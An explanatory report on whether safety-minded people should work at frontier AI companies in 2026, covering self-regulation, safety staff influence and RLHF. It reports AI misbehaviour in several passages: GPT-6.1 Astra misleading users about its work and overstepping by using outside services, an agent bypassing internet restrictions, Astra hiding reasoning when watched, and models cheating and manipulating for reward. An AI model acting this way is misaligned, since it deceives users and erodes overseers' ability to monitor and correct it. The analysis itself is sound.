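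US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court can infer an agreement from the companies' conduct without a signed contract. Warning a competitor about a security flaw carries little legal risk, but agreeing with the competitor to delay both companies' next models is much riskier because it resembles a cartel restricting supply, even if the motive is safety. Company lawyers therefore have most reason to block the agreements that could do most to slow a race.

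On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Even if the case fails, lawyers will probably sit in when employees discuss a slowdown with their counterparts at other companies.

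Competition for staff can spread a practice without any agreement between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He calls the general process a "race to the top". His essay doesn't name a practice that spread this way, and he has an obvious interest in the story. But if he is right, people can influence a company's rules by refusing its offer and explaining why, without working there.

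thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates may praise a practice in order to seem a good fit. He has a larger objection too. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. So a company that pulls its rivals towards better safety practices may also be pulling them towards more dangerous models.

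### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An independent external auditor would assess these controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

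The accord is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The companies have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They are also to announce by that day how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by then.

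This is better than the arrangement of 2023, which had no way to check whether anyone kept their commitments. It still falls short of what Wang and colleagues recommended, which was commitments that are precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public verification. The dates are precise, but "minimum standards" is vague. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same duties as Anthropic. The auditors will report to the boards, with no promise that their findings will be made public.

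The accord requires each of the six companies to have an internal safety team within four weeks of the December meeting. This may not create new jobs, because a company could meet the deadline by renaming an existing team.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a toxic gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main US chemical trade association responded later that decade with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme did not require outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for ignoring the codes.

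Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that had not joined. It used the emissions that US factories have to report to the government, weighted by how toxic each chemical is. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, a programme attracts companies that want the good name without the effort. The study covers only Responsible Care's first years, and companies chose whether to join, so it can't show exactly what each member would have done otherwise. It still gives good reason to doubt that signing a code changes behaviour by itself.

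The US nuclear industry did much better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the owners of other plants realised that one careless operator could turn the public against them all. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes it as unusually effective self-regulation. The Institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it has stronger leverage through insurance and government regulation. Operators must be members to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, which considers inspection results when it sets premiums, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke a plant's licence. The Institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to the Commission.

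| | US chemicals, early Responsible Care | US nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Members assess themselves | Industry institute inspects plants | Companies assess themselves and invite external assessors |
| Sanctions | None in practice | Peer pressure, insurance, the regulator | None under the accord |
| Harm to the rest from one firm's accident | Considerable | Severe | Probably large after a catastrophe, unclear otherwise |
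| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |

The comparison suggests that self-regulation works when someone checks compliance, when failure is penalized, and when each company would suffer badly from another's accident. AI companies made some progress on checking in the autumn of 2026, but there is still no penalty for breaking the accord. Trout expects a catastrophe at one AI developer to damage the whole industry's reputation and perhaps cause its collapse. The effect of smaller accidents is harder to predict, because customers who lose confidence in one developer can switch to another.

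Competition is the largest difference between AI and nuclear power. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so a plant manager in Ohio lost nothing by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely. An AI developer may give away a commercial advantage if it explains how it trains or monitors its models. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as at most the beginnings of something like the nuclear institute, with "a very long way to go". He works for a company that insures AI risks and favours compulsory insurance, which would make the insurer the industry's private regulator. His account of the nuclear case doesn't depend on that remedy, and it suggests that insiders would do well to push for inspections and penalties before they refine another set of principles.

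### Whether voluntary rules delay the law

Many critics worry that self-regulation replaces law. A company that can point to its framework, its auditors and its signature on an accord can more easily argue that legislation is unnecessary. Defenders reply that voluntary rules give legislators a model and show that a requirement is practical.

Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union, which is good evidence for the defenders. But legislators mostly adopted the duty to write and publish a framework. The promise to pause, which would have burdened companies the most, stayed voluntary until Anthropic withdrew it.

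Even the duty to publish can leave out a company's stronger safety policy. Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that this framework is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding about models used only internally. Amodei answered Calvin's wider criticisms with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including its support for the California law. The list is a fair defence of Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't give the Responsible Scaling Policy any legal force.

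The critics' case is stronger at the federal level. The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Three years later, the White House offered another voluntary agreement, and Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation", though the accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law. But it is hard to show that voluntary promises prevented a federal law, because Trump favoured light regulation anyway and Congress might have done nothing without them. The risk will be greater if Congress takes up a strong bill and companies either offer the accord as a substitute or support a weak federal standard that overrides stricter state laws.

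The nuclear industry combines self-regulation with government regulation, and its institute draws much of its power from a regulator that can close a plant. An employee who drafts an AI company's safety framework can prepare for a similar arrangement by writing rules that legislators could copy into law, where the company's board could not repeal them. Such rules would include a named test, a deadline and a stated consequence for failing.

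## The record of safety staff in changing company decisions

Even a good safety framework leaves executives with many decisions, such as whether a particular model goes on sale in October, how many chips the alignment team can use and which bills the company's lobbyists support. An employee can affect these decisions by having formal authority over them, by persuading a colleague who does, or by being so hard to replace that executives avoid choices that might make her leave.

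### Three sources of influence

The formal authority of safety staff depends on a written procedure and on executives who follow it even when it costs them money. If a launch needs the head of safety's signature but the chief executive can waive that requirement in an afternoon, the head of safety has little power to stop the launch. A safety team can also run an unwelcome experiment more easily if it controls its own computing power than if it has to ask every month for approval from people who may prefer to use that power for the next model.

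Safety staff's ability to persuade depends on trust and timing. A researcher whose judgement colleagues have relied on for years can get them to consider a danger that nobody has measured yet, while a newcomer usually needs a test result. Both have to speak before the decision is made, and a warning that passes through three managers may arrive late or in a milder form.

The force of a threat to leave depends on how hard the employee is to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. These researchers don't have to threaten to leave, because executives can guess what would drive them away. But the hardest people to replace are usually those who make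 a company's models more capable. A safety researcher may have this leverage only indirectly, if the people who build the models would be upset to see her go.

Interviewers can answer some of the questions this raises for a candidate, but people who used to hold the role can often answer them better.

| Source of influence | Signs that the post has it | Signs that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | The launch procedure requires the post-holder's approval, and a past refusal stood; the team has a written computing budget | The post-holder only gives advice; an executive can take back the team's computing power without notice |
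| Persuasion | The post-holder's manager attends release decisions; the team sees plans months ahead | The team hears about a release once the date is fixed |
| Threat of leaving | The company struggled to fill the post; model-builders rely on the work | The whole team could go without delaying a product |

### Releases and training runs that companies stopped

The best-documented case of safety work stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model wrote better than the version already on sale and could handle complex jobs alone. But in internal tests, OpenAI's researchers found that it sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without checking with them, even when that meant using outside services in risky ways. The company called off the launch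 on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

In this case staff found a problem and the leadership acted on it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also attributes the halt to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. It is less clear whether staff had to overcome any resistance from leadership. Customers have little use for an agent that lies about its work, so the flaws were bad for business as well as dangerous. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week, since a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents and Florida's attorney general was already suing the company. Safety staff's influence would face a much harder test if customers loved a model and only the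 safety team wanted to hold it back.

Digital Trends reports that, a week before shelving Astra, OpenAI also halted training of its most powerful models because an agent had bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

There are two further cases at Anthropic. Amodei has said that the company held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The company then postponed its next training run. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that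 Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical about the training delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, though, so the company probably did move the date.

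The public accounts credit the delay to Amodei or to Anthropic as a whole. The delay is therefore good evidence that a chief executive can slow a company down, but weak evidence that safety staff can make him do it. Safety staff may well have argued for it in private, but a candidate can't use arguments unknown outside the company as evidence of staff influence.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

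OpenAI's best-known safety team, Superalignment, lasted less than a year. The company created it in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be spent over four years.

In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. OpenAI then closed the team, saying it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

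Part of the problem was the promise's wording, which set a total for four years but no amount for any particular month. The company could give the team very little in the first year and still say that the rest was coming. The total was also a share of the chips OpenAI had in 2023, so it would become a smaller part of the company's computing power as OpenAI bought more. A candidate whose work needs a lot of computing power should ask for an amount per quarter and ask who can take it away.

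A few months before the team's collapse, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a threat to leave can be. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, which it had full authority to do. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and he returned within days. Transformer notes that Leike and three other safety-minded employees appear not to have signed, though Leike did call on the board to resign. The staff prevailed over the board because the company could not replace them. Such leverage helps safety only when enough of the staff care about safety, and in this case they were not using it to make the company more cautious.

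Two later teams at OpenAI fared differently. In October 2024 the company closed its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. Jain's safety systems team was testing products in 2026 and helped to stop one. Three teams are a small sample, but they suggest that a safety team lasts longer when the company needs its work to ship a product. If so, testers' jobs are more secure than those of researchers who study problems that may not appear for years, and that research is likely to suffer.

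### Ten concerned employees in a careless company

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, has considered how much safety staff could do with far less support than Superalignment had. He imagines a developer that is in a great hurry, expresses only token concern about the risks of AI, and employs ten people who are seriously worried about losing control of it. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, those ten might expect roughly 1% of the computing power, matching their share of the researchers. Shlegeris puts the figure at 3%, because much of what they would ask for is easy to justify on other grounds. For example, a company has ordinary business reasons to monitor how its staff use its models.

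Some safety researchers who have worked inside the companies think this is too hopeful. One also starts from 1% but cuts it to about 0.3%, because safety teams are not among the heaviest users of computing power and a careless company would value their work less than other research. Another doubts that such a company would devote so much to a subject it doesn't care about, and thinks 3% of a developer's computing power today is probably more than OpenAI promised Superalignment.

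The critics also dispute that the ten could get much done without bothering anyone. Large companies run complicated systems that only just work, so almost any useful safety measure makes somebody's job harder, and the ten have little to offer in return. Ten safety researchers picked at random would probably struggle, though a group with a few politically skilled people might manage. The critics concede that 0.3% of the computing power is enough for useful research, and that the group could probably check agents' activity after the fact without getting in many people's way.

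The Superalignment team's experience supports the critics on resources. If a team led by the chief scientist had trouble getting the computing power the company had publicly promised, ten junior people at a worse company should not expect three times their share. But the amount of computing power may matter less than how many colleagues have to change their habits. A candidate joining a company that seems careless should therefore prefer work that a small group can finish alone.

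### Staff influence on OpenAI's lobbying

Employees have had more visible success in influencing OpenAI's political activity. Curi reports that in 2026 the company moved from resisting regulation and candidates who favoured it towards working with legislators in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped bring about this change.

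An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that staff debate is good but that the company's policy positions ultimately come from what it sees in its technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. People close to the companies offered a third explanation, which was that voters had turned against AI, some regulation looked inevitable, and executives preferred shaping it to fighting it. All three would lead to the same change at about the same time, so the timing doesn't show which mattered most.

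A source close to the Trump administration gave somewhat better evidence, complaining to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Someone who wants the company to oppose regulation has no reason to flatter its safety staff, but may find it easier to blame them than to admit that the politics had changed. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that the money did not arrive and that OpenAI employees criticised the original gift as an attempt by the leadership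 to block regulation. In June OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more.

Outsiders claim some of the credit. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had made the group toxic. But some of the pressure came too late to explain the decision Brockman announced in June. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that about 100 Democratic campaign workers wrote an open letter against the group in September. OpenAI employees' own gifts of more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, became public only in July.

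Brockman's message is the strongest evidence that staff influenced the decision, because he privately named their discomfort as the problem months before The New York Times obtained the message. But he was writing to those same staff and had reason to tell them what they wanted to hear. The second payment was also late by then, so he may have had doubts of his own. Even so, this is the best-supported case of staff influence in 2026.

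It was also a fairly small win. The employees changed how one executive spent his own money, but Leading the Future had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and had already campaigned successfully against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favours stricter AI rules.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Anthropic has more staff who worry about catastrophe than most of its rivals do, so its lobbying should be where such people have the most influence. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been showing to a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the government would have to prove in court an imminent risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Wiblin adds that an order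 would expire after 45 days and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it.

The bill required companies to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done. He still thought it was weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill, because it gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and made an emergency shutdown harder.

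Bullock also saw a respectable reason for these choices, since a president could abuse such powers against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic has long argued that leading the field gives it influence in Washington, which it can use to press for rules strong enough for catastrophic risks. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks that it used this influence to protect its business. His criticism matters for anyone considering a policy job there, because much of the job's value depends on what the company asks policymakers to do.

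Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, published a defence of the company's draft bill, which thezvi reprints in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial enough to need a guard against abuse, but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the company had taken the damage threshold from California law and that it was probably time to revisit it. thezvi replied that the threshold was plainly too high, since the agents' break-in at Hugging Face would not have met it. He also thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with AI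 are irreversible.

The company changed its position in stages. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the bill. Cimino promised clearer language letting states set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. This was less generous than it sounded, because on 15 October, the day before the leak, the company had written to Governor Gavin Newsom to oppose any requirement for "kill switches" that turn off an entire model, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. On 30 November Amodei went much further, writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go beyond it in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from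 being sued.

Nearly all the visible pressure came from outside the company. Lawyers, bloggers and journalists read the leaked text within days and explained what was wrong with it. Wiblin complains that Anthropic had promoted the draft privately, which made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to object, and thezvi hurried to publish partly so that employees could start asking questions. Both remarks suggest many of the company's safety staff learned about the bill from the press. Some of them may have objected strongly afterwards, which could explain Amodei's shift in November, but public embarrassment could explain it equally well. An applicant for a policy role should ask whether the company's catastrophic-risk staff see draft legislation before the company shares it.

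### The employee letters of 2026

Early in the year, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter backing their competitor Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government still declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI took the contract. Employees could embarrass their own companies, but they had little influence over the Pentagon, which can always find another supplier. Employees did have some effect on what Anthropic could concede, since Curi reports that researchers complicated its later attempts to reach a deal.

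More than 1,100 employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The letter is hard to treat as a case of staff pushing management, because so many of the signatories were senior. Some of the more junior signatories may instead have followed the senior ones, because they could see that signing was safe.

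Two months later Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose title echoes the letter's. It appeared within days of Coxon's resignation, which several of Anthropic's safety researchers had publicly supported. The staff may have influenced him, but he and they may also have changed their minds independently for the same reasons. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer, and his employees could see the same progress and read about the same rogue agents. The letter probably made it easier for him to state his view, because he knew that a large part of the industry's workforce already agreed.

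The signatories had addressed the US government, but they have had less success there. The Straits Times reports that President Trump has dismissed the many calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

### Whether a newcomer can steer a company

Rogero, the MIRI employee who advises engineers to refuse these jobs, argues that nobody entering the field now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a company. A newcomer, he says, would have to reach an influential position without losing her own judgement, push the organisation against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks safety-minded people already tried this and failed because of the companies' incentives. He adds that even if they had succeeded at one company, the most reckless developer would still determine how fast the technology advanced.

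In 2026 OpenAI shelved a nearly finished model and Anthropic postponed a training run, which counts against part of this argument. It was reasonable to say that commercial incentives had won when Rogero wrote in June 2025, but those incentives have since changed, because rogue agents now lead to lawsuits, Senate hearings and trouble with recruitment. An employee who argues for caution is no longer always arguing against the company's interests, which should make her more persuasive than she would have been two years ago.

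The record mostly supports him on newcomers, however. The people who visibly affected decisions in 2026 were senior or in very short supply: a head of safety systems, chief executives, and researchers whom rivals would pay very large sums to hire. None of the cases shows a recent recruit changing a company's direction. Staff became more outspoken, but this did not obviously slow the field as a whole, given that METR found Anthropic was speeding up.

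Rogero's argument is weaker against more modest aims. A new tester who finds that a model lies about its work doesn't need to steer anyone if the launch procedure already sends her results to the person who decides. Somebody at OpenAI ran the tests that Astra failed, and that person's seniority probably mattered much less than the procedure. A newcomer can also make a real contribution to a collective effort, but a small one, since the July letter would have been just as effective with one signature fewer.

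Joining now and gaining influence later has become a riskier plan. Threatening to leave works only while companies are short of people, and AI is taking over a growing share of their research. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. As Tech Trenches notes, the company warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares still closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced its training delay, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. A longer delay while a rival was ahead would show more clearly how much influence the safety staff still have.

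## What the job gives to capabilities work and to the company's reputation

Even if a safety employee never changes a decision, her research may make her employer's next model more useful, and her name on the staff list may help the company look safer than it is. The fourth premise of the argument for taking such a job is that the work does more good than these effects do harm.

### The safety method behind ChatGPT

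Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of safety work that sped up the whole field. Researchers wanted it because nobody can write down exactly what an AI system should do. A programmer who rewards a cleaning robot for each piece of rubbish it picks up may get a robot that empties the bin and starts again. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a system could learn a goal from people's judgements. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip from each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour to make.

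For a chatbot, the method has three steps. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give every answer a score that predicts these rankings. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

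1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores therefore have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. In the third step, the chatbot practises on more requests without people rating its answers, and the training pushes it towards answers that score highly. The developers subtract a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the reward model only approximates what people like, and enough practice against it produces answers that score well but read badly.

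OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Long Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those of the original with 175 billion. Training the largest version this way took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had spent on training the original GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022, making chatbots a mass product. Introducing a series of lectures by Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Rob Wiblin called the method "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible".

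Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the method mattered little to companies' profits at that stage, since training models to imitate written answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have had more and more reason to develop it. He also thought alignment researchers needed a basic way to train models on human judgement before they could study where that judgement fails. OpenAI's 2022 comparison weakens his claim about profits, because people preferred models trained with all three steps to those trained only to imitate. His argument about timing is more convincing, because every company selling a language model wanted it to follow instructions. The safety researchers therefore probably brought chatbots forward by months rather than many years.

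The method has also done less for safety than its inventors hoped. It made models far easier to steer in ordinary use, but Christiano now says current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Companies could sell the more obedient models right away, but nobody yet knows how to get very capable systems to pursue the right goal. 80,000 Hours accepts that the method arguably sped up the field, though it guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance.

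Safety work can speed up a company without improving the model. Under its own policy, Anthropic could not release a model that needed level 3 safeguards until it had classifiers to block material on weapons. The engineers who built the classifiers made each release less dangerous and allowed it under the policy. They brought the release forward if the company would otherwise have waited for the classifiers. If it would have dropped the rule and released the model unprotected, they only reduced the risk.

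### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety team can also spend years improving a test score that would have improved anyway. Richard Ren and colleagues examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024), whose title is the usual word for presenting a company or its research as safer than it is, whether on purpose or not. They gave dozens of language models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, then combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighted average on which the models differed most. This score accounted for about three quarters of the variation between models. They then measured how closely each of many safety tests correlated with the capability score.

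Scores on several popular safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. A test of whether models repeat common misconceptions and a test of moral judgement each had a correlation with capability of about 0.8. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rank the models identically.) A company could therefore announce progress on either test after simply training a bigger model. Tests of social bias and of resistance to users' attempts to get round safeguards tracked capability much less. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

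These correlations weaken a team's claim to have caused an improvement in truthfulness. A candidate can ask what measure the team is trying to improve and whether the last three models improved on it without the team's help. The correlations don't show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable, and truthfulness still matters, since a model that stops repeating falsehoods is better whatever the cause.

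OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows that a model can improve on one safety property while getting worse on another. In one of the company's tests of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. However, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model began to recognise when researchers were watching and adjusted its explanations in response. The lower rate of misbehaviour makes Astra a better product, but customers don't choose a model because its reasoning is easy to check. Worse monitoring also makes it harder to know whether the lower rate would hold outside a test. Companies have the least commercial reason to pay for work on monitorability, so a safety employee who does it is less likely to be doing something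 the product teams would want done anyway.

### Which jobs speed up AI most

Most jobs at a frontier developer speed up AI, but by very different amounts. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours thought that scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power, contributed most. It expected better algorithms and better data to matter too, and considered work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and building applications, less important. The next month OpenAI released o1, whose skill at reasoning owed much to reinforcement learning after the main run, and other developers soon released similar models. Work after the main run now belongs much higher in the ranking, which matters here because many alignment researchers do that kind of work.

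Extending the same reasoning to safety jobs gives a rough order, from the smallest contribution to the largest.

| Job | How it could speed up AI | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Wins customers who need a secure supplier | Very small, and it denies the model to thieves |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Finds ways to draw more out of a model; a good result clears a launch | Small |
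| Writing the safety framework | Clears launches and reassures governments | Small |
| Studying how models deceive | May suggest better training methods | Usually small |
| Alignment training and monitoring of agents | Makes models more reliable, so people trust them with more work | Moderate, sometimes large |
| Product, sales and marketing | Brings in money for chips and staff | Moderate, and indirect |
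| Algorithms, chips and large training runs | Makes models more capable or cheaper | Largest |

A job's distance from the model is a poor guide to how much it advances capabilities. A chip designer may never train a model, yet cheaper chips speed up every model that runs on them. Robert O'Callahan, who worked on a new generation of AI chips at Google, resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought AI was already progressing too fast, according to his statement in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. It also matters how widely a company shares the work. A better way to train honest models helps one company if it stays secret, but if the company publishes it, rivals get both the safety gain and the more useful product.

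### The case for helping a careful company lead

An employee may accept that her work speeds up her employer and still think the job worthwhile, because otherwise a less careful company would lead. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026. It wrote that slowing down AI systems that improve themselves would be good, but that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*). After the White House accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi).

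In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, prefers a global pause but thinks people should prepare for not getting one. In that case, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts. With a six-month lead, they would have six months to do alignment research on models just short of superintelligence, and they would release their own system only when a careless rival was about to overtake them. Alexander calls this Plan C and admits that it is dangerous. It requires careful companies to be as far ahead as possible and to have excellent alignment teams, so it gives a safety employee a clear purpose even if some of her work adds to the lead.

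Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered him a month later in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as the view of technologists who openly want their own side to dominate. On both views, powerful AI is dangerous, "we are the good guys", and the good guys should therefore hurry. His objection is hard to answer because every company can believe this of itself, and if they all do, they race just as hard as if none of them cared about safety. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, adds that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue.

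Plan C also fails if the leading company does not use its lead for safety. After reading Anthropic's share prospectus in October, Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company would not slow down alone and wanted restraint to apply across the industry. A month later, Anthropic did postpone a training run alone, which is a point in its favour. But it chose that delay itself, and a delay of about two months is a much easier test than giving up first place.

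A company has options besides racing and stopping for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which one company stops capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. He argues that this would keep the company in business while testing whether others will slow down. A safety employee would be at least as useful to a company doing this as to one that is racing. She can therefore accept the case for helping the leading company without believing that every increase in speed is good for safety.

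The second defence of speeding up is that delay may only postpone faster progress. Suppose researchers hold back better training methods for two years while chip factories keep running. When someone does use the methods, there will be many more chips to run them on, and models may jump from harmless to dangerous. 80,000 Hours points out that society would then have less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do serious harm. In 2023, Christiano used this argument to defend his work on human feedback. He thought holding the method back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change.

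This argument depends on chips accumulating regardless of what models can do. But companies buy chips because models earn money, so work that makes models more useful also gets factories and data centres built sooner. The argument has also weakened over time. Using up the available progress early made some sense when dangerous models were far off and the early ones were safe to study. Christiano now expects much faster gains within a year or two and thinks the world should probably slow down immediately.

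### When AI does much of the research

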